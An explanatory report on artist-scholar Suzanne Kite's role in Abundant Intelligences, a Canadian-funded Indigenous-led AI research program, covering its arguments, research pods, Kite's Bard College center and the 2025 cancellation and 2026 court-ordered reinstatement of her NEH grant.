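# Suzanne Kite's role in Abundant Intelligences and Indigenous-led AI research

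## What is Abundant Intelligences, and how did Suzanne Kite come to it?

Abundant Intelligences is a six-year research program on designing artificial intelligence (AI) from the knowledge of Indigenous peoples. Indigenous researchers lead it and make up most of its team, which works from universities and community organizations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. Its directors argue that today's AI is based on too narrow an idea of intelligence. Suzanne Kite, an artist, composer and scholar, is one of its researchers and heads its group at Bard College in New York State. She had been writing about AI with one of the two directors since at least 2018, five years before the program received its main grant.

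Kite is Oglála Lakȟóta and an enrolled citizen of the Oglala Sioux Tribe. She grew up in Southern California, according to Montalvo Arts Center, a California artists' residency, and studied music composition at the California Institute of the Arts. She then earned a master's degree in fine arts at Bard and a PhD at Concordia University in Montreal. Her supervisor at Concordia was Jason Edward Lewis, a Hawaiian and Samoan professor of computation arts who started his career in Silicon Valley. Kite's research at Concordia drew on Lakota philosophy to imagine ethical protocols for AI, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, a 2023 article from the New Frontiers in Research Fund, the main funder of Abundant Intelligences.

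According to *Suzanne Kite*, a biography from Bard's Center for Curatorial Studies (CCS Bard), she now directs the college's Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI (the name is Lakota for "dreamer") and is Distinguished Artist in Residence and an assistant professor of American and Indigenous Studies. Her art includes performances that she controls through machine-learning interfaces and sculptures that begin in dreams, and she showed work in the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York. Much of her art is research-creation, a Canadian academic term for research done by making art, with the artwork as part of the result.

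### From an essay to a research program

The program goes back to an argument with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In November 2017 Ito published a manifesto, "Resisting Reduction", against the belief that computers can simulate the whole world and solve its problems. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) agreed with him that everything is interconnected, but objected that he still put human flourishing first. They wrote that many Indigenous peoples count animals, plants, rocks and winds as kin and have long-standing ways of treating them with respect. They proposed including AI systems in these relationships, and argued that treating them as tools or slaves would repeat the thinking behind colonization and slavery.

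Lewis, Kite, the historian Noelani Arista and the artist Archer Pechawis wrote the essay together. Three of them contributed first-person sections, with Arista drawing on Hawaiian thought, Pechawis on Plains Cree thought and Kite on Lakota thought. All four said they did not speak for any community, and Pechawis gave a good reason for this caution. When he raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party of mostly Native friends in early 2018, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote to him that AI had so far advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology, which was a bad sign for any kinship with it. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, said he would accept an AI into his circle of kin, "but with a proviso".

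Kite starts her section with ontology, an account of what exists and what kind of thing it is. She argues that people cannot form relations with AI until they have an account of who or what can be a relation, and that Western accounts exclude most of the objects around them. Lakota ontology already includes beings other than humans. She quotes her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), who speaks of the stones in his hand as ancestors that see and know things and want to help people. Because AI is made of materials from the earth as well as code, she argues, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with stones and with the mines they came from. She leaves open whether a machine has a spirit. In the Lakota cosmology she describes, spirits come from outside and humans cannot make them. She also declines to rank entities by whether they show enough intelligence to deserve a relationship.

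That last point separates her position from the more familiar question of whether AI might one day be conscious, since her argument would apply equally to a telephone. Pechawis's section does discuss self-aware machines, as deliberate speculation. Lewis and Kite later discussed the essay for MUTEK, a Montreal festival of electronic music and digital art.

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops followed in Hawaiʻi in the winter and spring of 2019. "Protocol" here means a community's rules for entering into and keeping up right relations with people, other beings, materials or knowledge, not a technical standard. Kite's example in the essay is the *huŋká*, the Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative. It requires feasts and gifts, and a person can perform it rightly or wrongly. Arista writes that Hawaiians avoid arguing at a meal when poi, a food made from the taro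 plant, is on the table, because in Hawaiian tradition the plant grew from the body of an ancestor.

The workshops drew on two lines of earlier work, according to *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024), the program's main academic paper. One was the 2018 essay. The other came from Australia, where Angie Abdilla and Robert Fitch had compared pattern recognition in robots with Aboriginal Songlines, which map territory orally. Participants brainstormed what AI might look like if Indigenous communities designed it, and in 2020 a large group published a position paper with a range of such design approaches. Kite co-wrote it, as did Lewis, Arista and Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand who later became the program's other director.

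Many of the workshop participants then helped write the funding proposal and joined the research team, according to OCAD University, a Toronto art and design university that takes part in the program. After the proposal won funding, Kite told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that the project was "a culmination of many years of conversations".

### Money, dates and people

Canada's federal New Frontiers in Research Fund supports high-risk, high-reward interdisciplinary research. Abundant Intelligences entered the fund's 2022 Transformation competition, which asked for letters of intent in January 2022 and full applications that September. Two federal ministers announced the results on 25 April 2023, and the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2023) reported six winning projects.

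The fund put the award at more than $22 million and OCAD University at nearly $23 million, so it came to a little under C$23 million. The University of Hawaiʻi (2023) rounded it to C$23 million, or about US$17 million. The award was close to the C$24 million maximum listed in *New Frontiers in Research Funding*, an online guide to the competition, which also states that the grant runs for six years and cannot be renewed.

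Other funders have added to it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Concordia University* grant page lists US$500,000 for the program in 2023, as flexible support over three years and seven months. Kite's center at Bard won a separate grant of the same size from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2024. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave Lewis a partnership grant. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) supports the local work, led by Whaanga, through its Catalyst funding.

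Lewis directs the program from Concordia and Whaanga from Massey. According to the Abundant Intelligences website, the current funding runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029.

In April 2023 the team had 37 co-investigators and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organizations. A later, undated count by the program lists 48 people from 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organizations. Ground News' *A new research program is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* (2026), a machine-made summary of press coverage from June 2026, gives the number as "48-plus". The academic side has therefore grown while the number of community organizations has fallen by a third. The drop may reflect a different way of counting, but it is notable because the program puts so much emphasis on community leadership. In 2024, Lewis and colleagues counted members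 from 16 Indigenous communities in New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and Africa.

Abundant Intelligences' *Partners* page includes Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that works to revive the Māori language. It also lists the Native BioData Consortium, a group of Indigenous scientists and bioethicists that keeps biological samples on the land of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe.

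### Three axes

The program sorts its work into three strands, which it calls axes. Its central term is "Indigenous Knowledge systems", which Lewis and colleagues use to mean bodies of knowledge that grow out of the circumstances of specific Indigenous peoples and have produced well-tested, lasting practices for keeping a community thriving. People often hold and pass on this knowledge in ceremony, speech-making, weaving, song or dreams, and much of it is never written down. The term is plural because Lakota knowledge and Māori knowledge, for example, are different systems, and the program does not try to merge them.

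Teams on the Integrations axis look for ways to join these systems with the frameworks that AI researchers ordinarily use. This takes a good deal of talking, because a language keeper and a computer scientist need time to find common terms and to trust each other's aims. The second axis, Imaginaries, is about the future. Its teams hold workshops, modelled on those of 2019, in which a group works out a shared picture of the AI it would want and turns it into speculative designs. Teams on the Intelligences axis apply Indigenous perspectives to technical problems in AI, such as how to train a language system on a language with few speakers and little written text. They also do most of the prototype building.

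All three run for the whole six years, but Abundant Intelligences puts the stress on each in turn:

| Axis | Years of emphasis | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | 1 and 2 | March 2023 to February 2025 |
| Imaginaries | 3 and 4 | March 2025 to February 2027 |
| Intelligences | 5 and 6 | March 2027 to February 2029 |

At the end of 2026, the program is still in its Imaginaries years, so its timetable does not call for finished systems yet.

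### How a pod works

Most of the research happens in pods, local groups that each work out of an Indigenous-centered media or technology lab and have ties to particular communities. A pod brings knowledge holders, language keepers and artists together with engineers and scientists. Lewis explained why the project uses pods in *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in The Eastern Door, the newspaper of the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, near Montreal. Researchers find it easy to promise collaboration with an Indigenous community, he said, "and then not actually do it". The pods are meant to make that promise harder to break by keeping most of the work close to the people it concerns.

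The program began with three founding pods, in Alberta, Hawaiʻi and New Zealand, and expected to add at least three more. Kite's was not among the three. The New Frontiers in Research Fund described her in 2023 as still forming a pod in the United States, and by 2024 it was one of four:

| Pod | Where it works | Communities | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | University of Lethbridge, Alberta, and Western University, Ontario | Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) and Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) | AI systems that take in stories from speech, song and poetry, and virtual environments based on them |
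| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae Aina | University of Hawaiʻi, West Oʻahu | Native Hawaiian | Tools to help people make decisions about soil and land |
| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North, New Zealand | Māori | AI tools for Māori data on language, culture, health and genealogy |
| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York | Lakota communities, including in Rapid City, South Dakota | Wearable and digital technologies, through performance, sound and visual art |

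Concordia University's press release *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, about the 2024 paper, lists five labs because it counts Lethbridge and Western separately.

Lewis and colleagues divide a pod's work into six phases, which they expect to overlap. Researchers first listen to community members to understand how their knowledge works and what they might want from a technology. Everyone then imagines together how that knowledge and computing could meet. In the third phase, which the program calls formalizing, the team works with the knowledge holders to pick out key concepts and the relations between them and write these down in a form that a machine can process. Developers use the result to build datasets, models and algorithms. They then test prototypes with the community and revise them. In the last phase, the community makes the technology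 part of its ordinary practices.

The third phase looks like the hardest, because the meaning of a song or a planting custom depends partly on who performs it, where and when, and data structures tend to leave out that context. Lewis and colleagues concede that the gap between the two kinds of knowledge may be too wide to bridge, but they think the attempt is worth making even if it only finds the limit.

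The Hawaiian pod is an example of what the method is supposed to produce. In the 2018 essay, Arista respelled *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, as *ʻĀIna* to include "AI" and suggest that people should treat AI as they treat the land that feeds them. Scholars in Hawaiʻi took the pun as a starting point for a project on soil. They argue that existing farm software advises growers on how to get the most out of a field. The pod wants tools that combine soil science measurements with the history of a landscape preserved in Hawaiian practice, and that advise people on what the soil needs from them. In New Zealand, team members travel to *marae*, the communal grounds of Māori tribes, and hold *wānanga*, intensive discussions that are supposed to shape the software's underlying design.

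All pods follow rules on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how others collect, store and use data from and about them. The rules come from the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) of First Nations in Canada and the CARE principles of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. Data sovereignty is a pressing issue in machine learning, which needs a great deal of data that developers have often gathered with little regard for the people it came from. Each pod must therefore explain to participants how an AI system might use what they share.

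Kite, Lewis and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan organized the first gathering under the program's name, a residency at Montalvo in May and June 2023, before most of this was in place. Pechawis was among the eight participants. Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report* names the 2019 workshops as its inspiration. After the paper appeared in October 2024, Lewis told The Eastern Door that scaling up was hard and that the team had spent most of the previous year hiring staff and writing policies. Concordia then had six people on the program, and the pods had hired about a dozen more.

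## What does the program say is wrong with AI, and what does it want instead?

Lewis and colleagues made the program's case in their 2024 paper in *AI & Society*. Its authors are the program's two directors and Ceyda Yolgörmez, a postdoctoral fellow at Concordia. Suzanne Kite is not among them, but the paper cites the essay she co-wrote in 2018, in which she declined to make intelligence the test of who deserves a relationship. Lewis and colleagues instead want a wider definition of intelligence.

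### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Most AI research relies on a narrow epistemology, an account of what counts as knowledge and how people gain it. The authors call this account Western rationalist.
2. It leaves out other ways of knowing, including the knowledge that people keep in stories, songs and dance.
3. The omission gives researchers a poor model of intelligence, and it leads them to build systems that are biased against people who are not white, male or Western.
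4. AI therefore needs new foundations as well as better rules, and Indigenous Knowledge systems can supply some of them.

To support the first step, the authors list assumptions they find in the design of computer systems. Designers assume the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first. They treat culture as a by-product of human life and text as separable from its context. They consider knowledge useful only if it helps someone reach a goal by rational means.

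The paper mainly criticizes a 2007 definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent's score is the reward it can expect, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Lewis and colleagues like the idea that intelligence depends on how an agent and its surroundings interact, but they object that the definition still treats the agent as a single, self-contained thing that matters more than the culture and relationships it arrives into. They think a large part of the question of intelligence is who decides which actions are worth valuing. A defender could argue that designers may choose any reward they like, including the welfare of a whole village, but someone would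 still have to make that choice.

They also object to where the definition came from. Legg and Hutter drew on a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which also ranked racial groups by average IQ. Gottfredson had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed and 48 refused. This history is ugly, but it is weak evidence against the 2007 formula, which involves neither IQ tests nor race. The paper gives a better reason to be wary of any single scale of intelligence when it cites the philosopher Stephen Cave, who traced how colonizers and eugenicists used such rankings to justify their power over other people.

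"We don't have an AI ethics problem, we have an AI epistemology problem," Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund in 2023. In a hypothetical case, a child welfare agency's software rates Indigenous families as risky more often than others. An ethics team might compare error rates between groups and adjust the software until they match. On Lewis's view, the mistake comes earlier, in what the software counts as a family. If it records only parents, a child raised by her grandparents and aunts looks neglected. Matching error rates will not reveal this if the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake.

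Both directors have kept to this position. In *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, an abstract for a talk at the Zurich University of the Arts, Lewis describes biased systems as symptoms of a mistaken picture of the person who knows things. *This thinking life*, Glean Report's notice for a June 2026 webinar by Whaanga, attributes the problem to AI's Western foundations and not simply to bias or misuse.

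### An individual user or a kinship group

Lewis told the fund, for example, that AI researchers tend to assume a user is an individual looking after her own interests, and that they model intelligence on the same sort of person. In the cultures of the program's members, he said, someone like that would seem "selfish, foolish, not a good community member, and not intelligent". Whaanga wants to start from the *hapū*, the Māori kinship group, when designing tools for language, culture and well-being.

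Whaanga stated this as an aim, not a design, but a hypothetical example can illustrate what would change. Suppose a woman has recordings of her late grandmother reciting the family's genealogy, and she asks an AI system to transcribe them and put them on a website. A system designed for an individual user would need only her consent, and it would succeed if she was pleased with the result. Developers designing for a hapū would treat the recordings as the concern of everyone who descends from the people named in them. They would need to find out which relatives can approve a transcription and which names outsiders should not hear. The system might slow her down by sending her to a cousin who knows the correct pronunciation. Success would mean that more of the family could recite the genealogy a few years later.

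Ordinary software can already handle the permissions, but training is harder. Developers commonly improve chatbots by having individual people rate individual answers, and nobody rating an answer can know how it will affect a family over several years. The designers would also have to decide who speaks for the group when its members disagree, and how to protect someone who wants to keep a diagnosis from her relatives. Lewis and colleagues plan agreements under which communities keep the rights to their cultural property and share in decisions about its use. These agreements protect a community from researchers, but they do much less to protect a person in conflict with her own community.

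### Abundance and scarcity

The paper calls its alternative "abundance", by which it means ways of knowing rather than more output. These ways of knowing leave future generations more than the present one takes, encourage sharing with the other beings in a place, and oblige people to sustain one another. Lewis and colleagues contrast abundance with a "scarcity mindset", which they blame for the extraction and exploitation that helped to erase Indigenous peoples. Yolgörmez told Concordia University that AI has inherited colonial ideas about intelligence, including an emphasis on industry and production.

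The difference is clearest in how people gather data. A company that fears falling behind its rivals copies as much text from the internet as it can. A team that aims for abundance would take only what a community agreed to share, and would try to leave the community with something new, such as a usable archive or young people who can build the next system themselves. Lewis concedes that this yields "miniscule" amounts of data by industry standards, but he thinks the shortage could push researchers toward new methods for small languages.

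Abundance is still vague as a design aim. The paper contains no rule for choosing between the sharing that generosity calls for and the withholding that data sovereignty often involves. Its authors expect difficult discussions about what the pods can share even with each other. They also propose no way to measure whether a system has left a community with more than it had before.

### Does bias come from ideas about knowledge?

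The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because bias has simpler explanations, such as the data a system is trained on. According to the United Nations (2026), an AI tool asked for a picture of Indigenous people will probably return figures in feathered headpieces and beadwork, and poor representation in the training data may reduce thousands of communities to a few stereotypes. More and better photographs would presumably fix much of that without changing the epistemology. Some of the program's own evidence also fits this explanation. Lewis and colleagues support their claim that AI is flawed with several studies, including a 2017 paper in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan and two co-authors, who found that software picks up human biases from the text it learns from.

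If incomplete data is the only cause of AI bias, the bias should fade as datasets become more complete. If the program is right, some will remain, because much Indigenous knowledge is not in text, its holders may refuse to share it, and someone must still decide how to label it and what counts as a correct answer. The paper reports no test of this. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) take a view closer to the program's. In *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, they argue that AI can help revive endangered languages or deepen old injustices, depending on whether developers build in Indigenous Knowledges from the start.

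Money and ownership offer another explanation. A company could adopt a very broad account of knowledge and still copy a community's recordings without asking, if doing so is profitable. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Indigenous projects depend on cloud platforms, mineral supply chains and data markets that they do not control. They warn that the AI industry could acknowledge Indigenous AI and leave its own systems largely unchanged. Maui Hudson, a researcher at the University of Waikato, co-wrote the CARE principles that the program's pods follow.

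Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that partners with the program, is a good test of how far a community can get by controlling its own data. In ten days it collected more than 200,000 spoken phrases from 2,500 people, about 300 hours of labelled speech. Its engineers have used its speech data to build Māori speech recognition and a transcription service, and a licence requires that any use of the data benefit Māori. It did this without redefining intelligence, which counts against the program's stronger claims. The program's supporters could reply that the trust that brought in 2,500 contributors and the idea of guardianship behind the licence come from Māori thought.

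Lewis and colleagues write that AI's failings result "in part" from Western epistemologies, which allows for other causes. Lewis's slogan lacks this qualification, and the qualified version is much easier to defend.

Sapignoli and Hudson also worry that writing about Indigenous peoples solely as an alternative to Western technology makes them into outsiders and hides how long they have borrowed and adapted tools from elsewhere. They do not direct this criticism at the program, and the 2024 paper guards against it to some extent by stating that Indigenous ways of knowing include forming and testing hypotheses, and that Indigenous peoples do not all share the same values. The paper is less careful with the category "Western", since the wider view of intelligence it cites comes partly from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Howard Gardner, who both work within Western science.

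### Whether to build AI at all

Some critics see the problem with AI as a lack of consent, which a better theory of knowledge would not fix. Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their permission.

Lewis told The Eastern Door that the program's members are skeptics and know that many people disagree with their decision to engage with AI. He argued that AI is going to happen anyway and that ignoring it would be very bad for Indigenous people. He would rather "create our own table" than fight for a seat at someone else's. Kite also prefers building new systems to criticizing existing ones. Kamuela Enos, a co-applicant for the grant, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that people should be free to adapt anything new for their community's well-being, and should answer for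 the problems that come with it.

This reply is strongest where a community controls both the data and the model. The reply is weaker if a pod has to build on a commercial model, because the company may have trained it on the material Sinclair has in mind.

### From aims to working methods

Tikanga in Technology, a related project that Hudson led at Waikato from 2020 to 2025, ran into that difficulty (*tikanga* are Māori protocols). Whaanga belonged to one of its teams, led by Te Taka Keegan, who had earlier led development of Google's Māori-language interface. Keegan tested how well existing models answered questions in Māori and looked into making a Māori generative model. He concluded that building one from scratch would cost too much. Developers could instead adapt existing large models and give them controlled access to collections of Māori knowledge in repositories under Māori control.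 Sapignoli and Hudson write that the project's researchers started out hoping to decolonize AI but had to make pragmatic decisions and adapt what already existed.

Abundant Intelligences has technical plans in five areas: language, storytelling, care of the land, systems of several interacting agents, and models of how people learn from their social surroundings. Language is the closest to an ordinary research problem, because a team can measure how well a system trained on little data performs. For systems of several agents, the paper proposes that the agents set goals by consensus and learn by watching one another. Engineers could build such systems and compare them with standard ones.

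Karim Jerbi, a neuroscientist at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that learning from more diverse perspectives and values will make AI "better and more robust". Researchers could test this, and a positive result would probably persuade more engineers than the argument about epistemology. For now, Sapignoli and Hudson group Abundant Intelligences with projects that put speculative work first, which fits the program's timetable.

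### What the other pods have made

The Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) pod in Alberta, led by Amethyst First Rider and Leroy Little Bear, has shown the most work in public. Hess Gallery's *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* describes an exhibition of two years of the pod's work, held at the University of Lethbridge from 17 October 2025 to 23 January 2026. Nine artists showed virtual environments, games, sound works, paintings, architectural designs and quillwork, and a group of Elders and knowledge holders advised them throughout. The program had five pods by the time of the exhibition.

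The University of Lethbridge's *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* describes two of the activities around the show. Michelle Sylvestre made a quiz, modelled on the game show *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?*, in which visitors follow clues about how culture, history and power shape AI. The graduate student Blair Many Fingers led a session in which people made a tipi craft while listening to stories related to the Niitóyis Research Paradigm Framework, which was on display in the gallery. This is a substantial body of work by the standards of research-creation, but the gallery's description mentions only interactive technologies, and none of the story-based AI systems that the pod originally planned.

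In late 2024, the program's annual meeting in New Zealand included a stop at Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori tertiary institution. Its chief executive, Wiremu Doherty, complained there that AI gives instant access to knowledge with "no regard for time and provenance", according to the institution's *Integrating AI with indigenous knowledge*. In Māori thought, knowledge carries obligations to the people it came from, so addressing his complaint could require an AI system to record who passed the knowledge on and on what terms.

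Petera Hudson's doctoral thesis, finished at Massey in 2024, goes further toward a method by identifying 21 elements of Māori knowledge and protocol that developers can use when designing algorithms. A 2025 University of Waikato report on Tikanga in Technology draws on the thesis and on work from Abundant Intelligences. But Tikanga in Technology funded the thesis, so Abundant Intelligences deserves at most part of the credit.

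## What is Kite's part in the program, and what happened to her center's funding?

Kite joined Abundant Intelligences as a co-investigator, one of the researchers who carry out the grant's work. By November 2025 she was also a codirector with a four-year term, according to Bard College. Bard describes the job as helping to run the program's operations, with a focus on finding more support for its artists' and scholars' own research projects. The announcement refers to Lewis as codirector and does not mention Whaanga, so it is unclear whether the program now has three directors.

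In the same announcement, Lewis called Kite "one of our key co-investigators" and her lab at Bard one of the program's six main research nodes. (The program had five pods that autumn, so he may have been counting differently.) He also called her a co-founder of the field of Indigenous AI because she co-wrote "Making Kin with the Machines", which he considers the field's seminal text. Lewis co-wrote the essay too, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But Rural Intelligence, a regional magazine that profiled Kite's center in March 2026, also reported that many people regard the essay as the field's founding text.

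### The Montalvo residency

Kite's earliest documented role under the program's name was co-organizing the 2023 Montalvo residency. The participants were Cree, Lakota, Hawaiian, Mohawk, Anishinaabe, Mvskoke (Creek) and Nakota. The organizers wanted them to come up with "future imaginaries", pictures of how computers might one day express the many ways people act intelligently.

The group worked from four questions. How should Indigenous people and their allies relate to AI? What can Indigenous accounts of knowledge and existence add to the worldwide debate about AI? What would a future where AI helps humans and non-humans flourish look like? How could the answers become design guidelines for the people who build AI?

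The last question was the most practical, and the residency does not seem to have settled it. Abundant Intelligences lists five discussion topics as the residency's outcomes, but no guidelines or designs. The group discussed what gets lost when people translate Indigenous concepts into other forms of knowledge, a difficulty that the pods face too. It also discussed how relationships differ when people start from Indigenous ideas of relation, how the structure of a language shapes a culture, and how to keep a sense of the sacred when thinking about extraction in digital settings. The fifth topic, which included dreams as "coded intelligence", is the closest to Kite's own art and to the work her center later took up, although the program does not credit any topic to a particular resident.

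### The center at Bard

Kite was still forming her pod in 2023. By August 2024 it had a name, a home at Bard and the promise of federal money. On its website, the Wíhaŋble S'a Center gives itself four aims:

1. To be a hub where Indigenous protocols shape how people develop AI.
2. To work out ethical, legal and social frameworks for AI that are grounded in Indigenous knowledge and practice.
3. To write guidelines for AI technology on that basis, as a new model for developers.
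4. To keep Indigenous scholars and AI researchers working together, so that future AI research becomes more diverse.

The center lists its activities as making art, using the art to explain its research to the public, developing AI tools and publishing on Indigenous research methods. These are broad aims, and none has a date or a specific product attached.

Kite's pod has two community partners, both Native-led arts organizations. Racing Magpie, in Rapid City, South Dakota, connects the center to Lakota communities. Forge Project is in Taghkanic, New York, near the college. The pod's distance from South Dakota is unusual because the program set up pods to keep research close to the people it concerns. Kite's extended family lives on the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota, but the center's rooms, students and events are in the Hudson Valley, on the homelands of the Munsee and Mohican peoples.

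Kite has tried to take account of whose land the center is on. At its open house in March 2026, visitors scraped the hair from a deer hide donated by one of her neighbors. She told Rural Intelligence that she would like to get next year's hide from hunters connected with the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, whose Mohican ancestors lived in the area until colonists pushed them out. This is a small example of what the program calls protocol, because it would bring the center into a relationship with the people whose land it uses.

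The center occupies several rooms in a former seminary on Bard's Massena Campus, which the college bought in 2023. It holds an open house twice a year, and 35 to 40 people came to the one in March, most of them Bard students or people connected with the center. They tanned hide, tasted maple sap, ate together and heard research talks. The center describes such land-based practices as the root of its approach to ethical AI tools. Kite explained the connection through reciprocity, which she considers the most important Indigenous ethical value. It means that people should give more than they take, and then celebrate by eating together. How this principle would change the design of software is much less clear than how it applies to a feast, and Kite said that "we're just at the beginning now".

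### The 2024 grant

On 27 August 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research in fields such as history and philosophy, announced $2.72 million for five new AI research centers. These grants were the first in a program that responded to President Biden's executive order on AI. Bard's share was $500,000, and NEH (2024) named Kite as project director.

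In return, a team from the United States and Canada would run a joint research program, hold symposia and develop teaching modules for workshops. It would also publish articles and a book on Indigenous protocols for AI development, which would guide the design of wearable and other digital technologies. Bard College also planned research fellowships, visiting scholars and a dedicated facility at Massena. Kite called the award "a recognition of the importance of American Indian perspectives" in AI.

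Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, told Techstrong AI that too many academic centers look only at AI's hypothetical downsides. He hoped the five new centers would also study how AI could expand the economy and improve health, and not produce "more AI-bashing hysteria" at public expense. But Veljko Dubljevic, who was to direct the center at North Carolina State University, said most AI funding had gone into basic science and technology, with little support for ethical and philosophical work.

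Thierer was speaking about the centers in general, and his worry does not fit Kite's very well. The first and fourth of her center's four aims involve working with AI developers, and Kite is more interested in creating new systems than in criticizing old ones. She told Rural Intelligence that the center supports any Indigenous-led AI research, which often looks nothing like ChatGPT or Claude. Still, none of the aims mentions economic growth or health, the benefits Thierer had in mind, and three of the center's student researchers are studying the environmental harm AI causes. He would probably have found the center constructive but not what he was asking for.

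### The cancellation

The grant began on 1 January 2025 and was supposed to last three years. The Trump administration took office that month. In March, Shelly Lowe, the NEH chair, who is Navajo and had announced the AI centers, left "at the direction of Trump". According to Benallie, a reporter for the Native news outlet ICT, Lowe had made work with Native communities a priority and created the agency's first advisory post for Native and Indigenous affairs, which no longer exists.

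At the start of April the NEH cancelled grants on a huge scale. The American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026) reproduces the agency's cancellation list for organizations, dated 1 April 2025, which later became an exhibit in court. The list marks Bard's award for termination and shows $0 paid out and $500,000 remaining. The other four AI centers are on it too, also with nothing paid:

| Institution | Subject of the center | NEH award | Planned grant period |
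|---|---|---|---|
| Bard College | Indigenous protocols for AI | $500,000 | January 2025 to December 2027 |
| University of Richmond | Social, cultural and legal questions, especially about visual AI | $491,863, plus $226,602 in matching funds | January 2025 to December 2027 |
| University of California, Davis | Democratization of AI | $499,717 | February 2025 to January 2028 |
| North Carolina State University | Ethics of AI agents | $500,000 | July 2025 to June 2028 |
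| University of Oklahoma | Generative AI and creativity | $498,129 | July 2025 to June 2028 |

Two of the five grants had not even started, which explains why they show no payments. Bard's had been running for three months.

At the Richmond center, the cancellation came after its director, Lauren Tilton, had worked on the project for two years. She expected to open that fall with a group of colleges across the Southeast, but then received a letter ending the funding immediately, Michigan Public (2025) reported, which she called "incredibly painful."

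Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, had used ChatGPT to help pick many of the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave it descriptions of about 1,160 grants and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of them, apparently including a center for AI ethics. Fox also made a list of search keywords, which included "indigenous" and "tribal", according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS).

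Kite's center at Bard may have lost its grant because the NEH's one-line description of the project contains the word "Indigenous." But the list that includes Bard's grant also includes all four of the other AI centers, and none of their descriptions mentions Indigenous people. The administration also cancelled grants that nobody had marked as DEI, simply because the Biden administration had awarded them, and this could also explain why Bard is on the list.

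### The ruling and the offer to reinstate

ACLS and two other scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and a group of individual grantees brought a second case. Judge Colleen McMahon decided both cases on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. She ruled that the mass termination violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for viewpoints the government disliked, and that it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE's staff had no legal authority to choose which grants to end.

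The government argued that a court would need to examine each grant separately to see whether it was about DEI. McMahon disagreed. She wrote that many of the DEI labels were wrong, but that their accuracy did not matter because any grant with the label was marked for termination. So the ruling does not depend on whether a center for Indigenous AI, like Bard's, counts as DEI.

She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, to notify every affected grantee, and not to use the mass termination as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The government may not cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. But her order does not require it to pay anyone immediately, and the NEH can still act against an individual grant for a lawful reason.

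The NEH began to comply the next month. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June, sets out the procedure. A university must first submit a form confirming that it still wants to do the project and has the staff for it. The agency reviews the form and may ask for changes. The grant becomes active again, and the university can draw money, only when the NEH issues a revised award notice. The NEH warned that it was short of staff and the process could take several months. Grantees had until 30 November 2026 to reply without requesting an extension, and the agency may close the grants of those who did not.

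Reinstatement restores only the old balance, so Bard could receive at most its original $500,000. It can claim eligible project costs from the months when the grant was inactive. The NEH also extends grants that had over a year left when it cancelled them, adding the length of the interruption plus three months for restarting. If the NEH had finished reinstating Bard's grant on 31 August 2026, for example, the interruption would count as 16 months. By the method in the agency's worked example, the grant's end date would then move from December 2027 to July 2029, five months after the current funding for Abundant Intelligences runs out.

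*Times Higher Education* also reported the offer in *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). According to ACLS, the associations are still pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and the elimination of programs. As of early December 2026, the public record does not show whether Bard applied for reinstatement, whether the NEH granted it, or whether Bard has received any of the money.

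### Conflicting accounts of the money

Sources also conflict on whether the center received any NEH grant money before the ruling. In its March 2026 profile, when the terminations were still in effect, Rural Intelligence called the center "federally funded". It reported that researchers there were using an EEG machine, which measures electrical activity in the brain, and that the center had bought it with the NEH grant. The profile omits the cancellation and the date of the purchase. However, the NEH's own list shows that Bard had received none of the award when the agency cancelled it.

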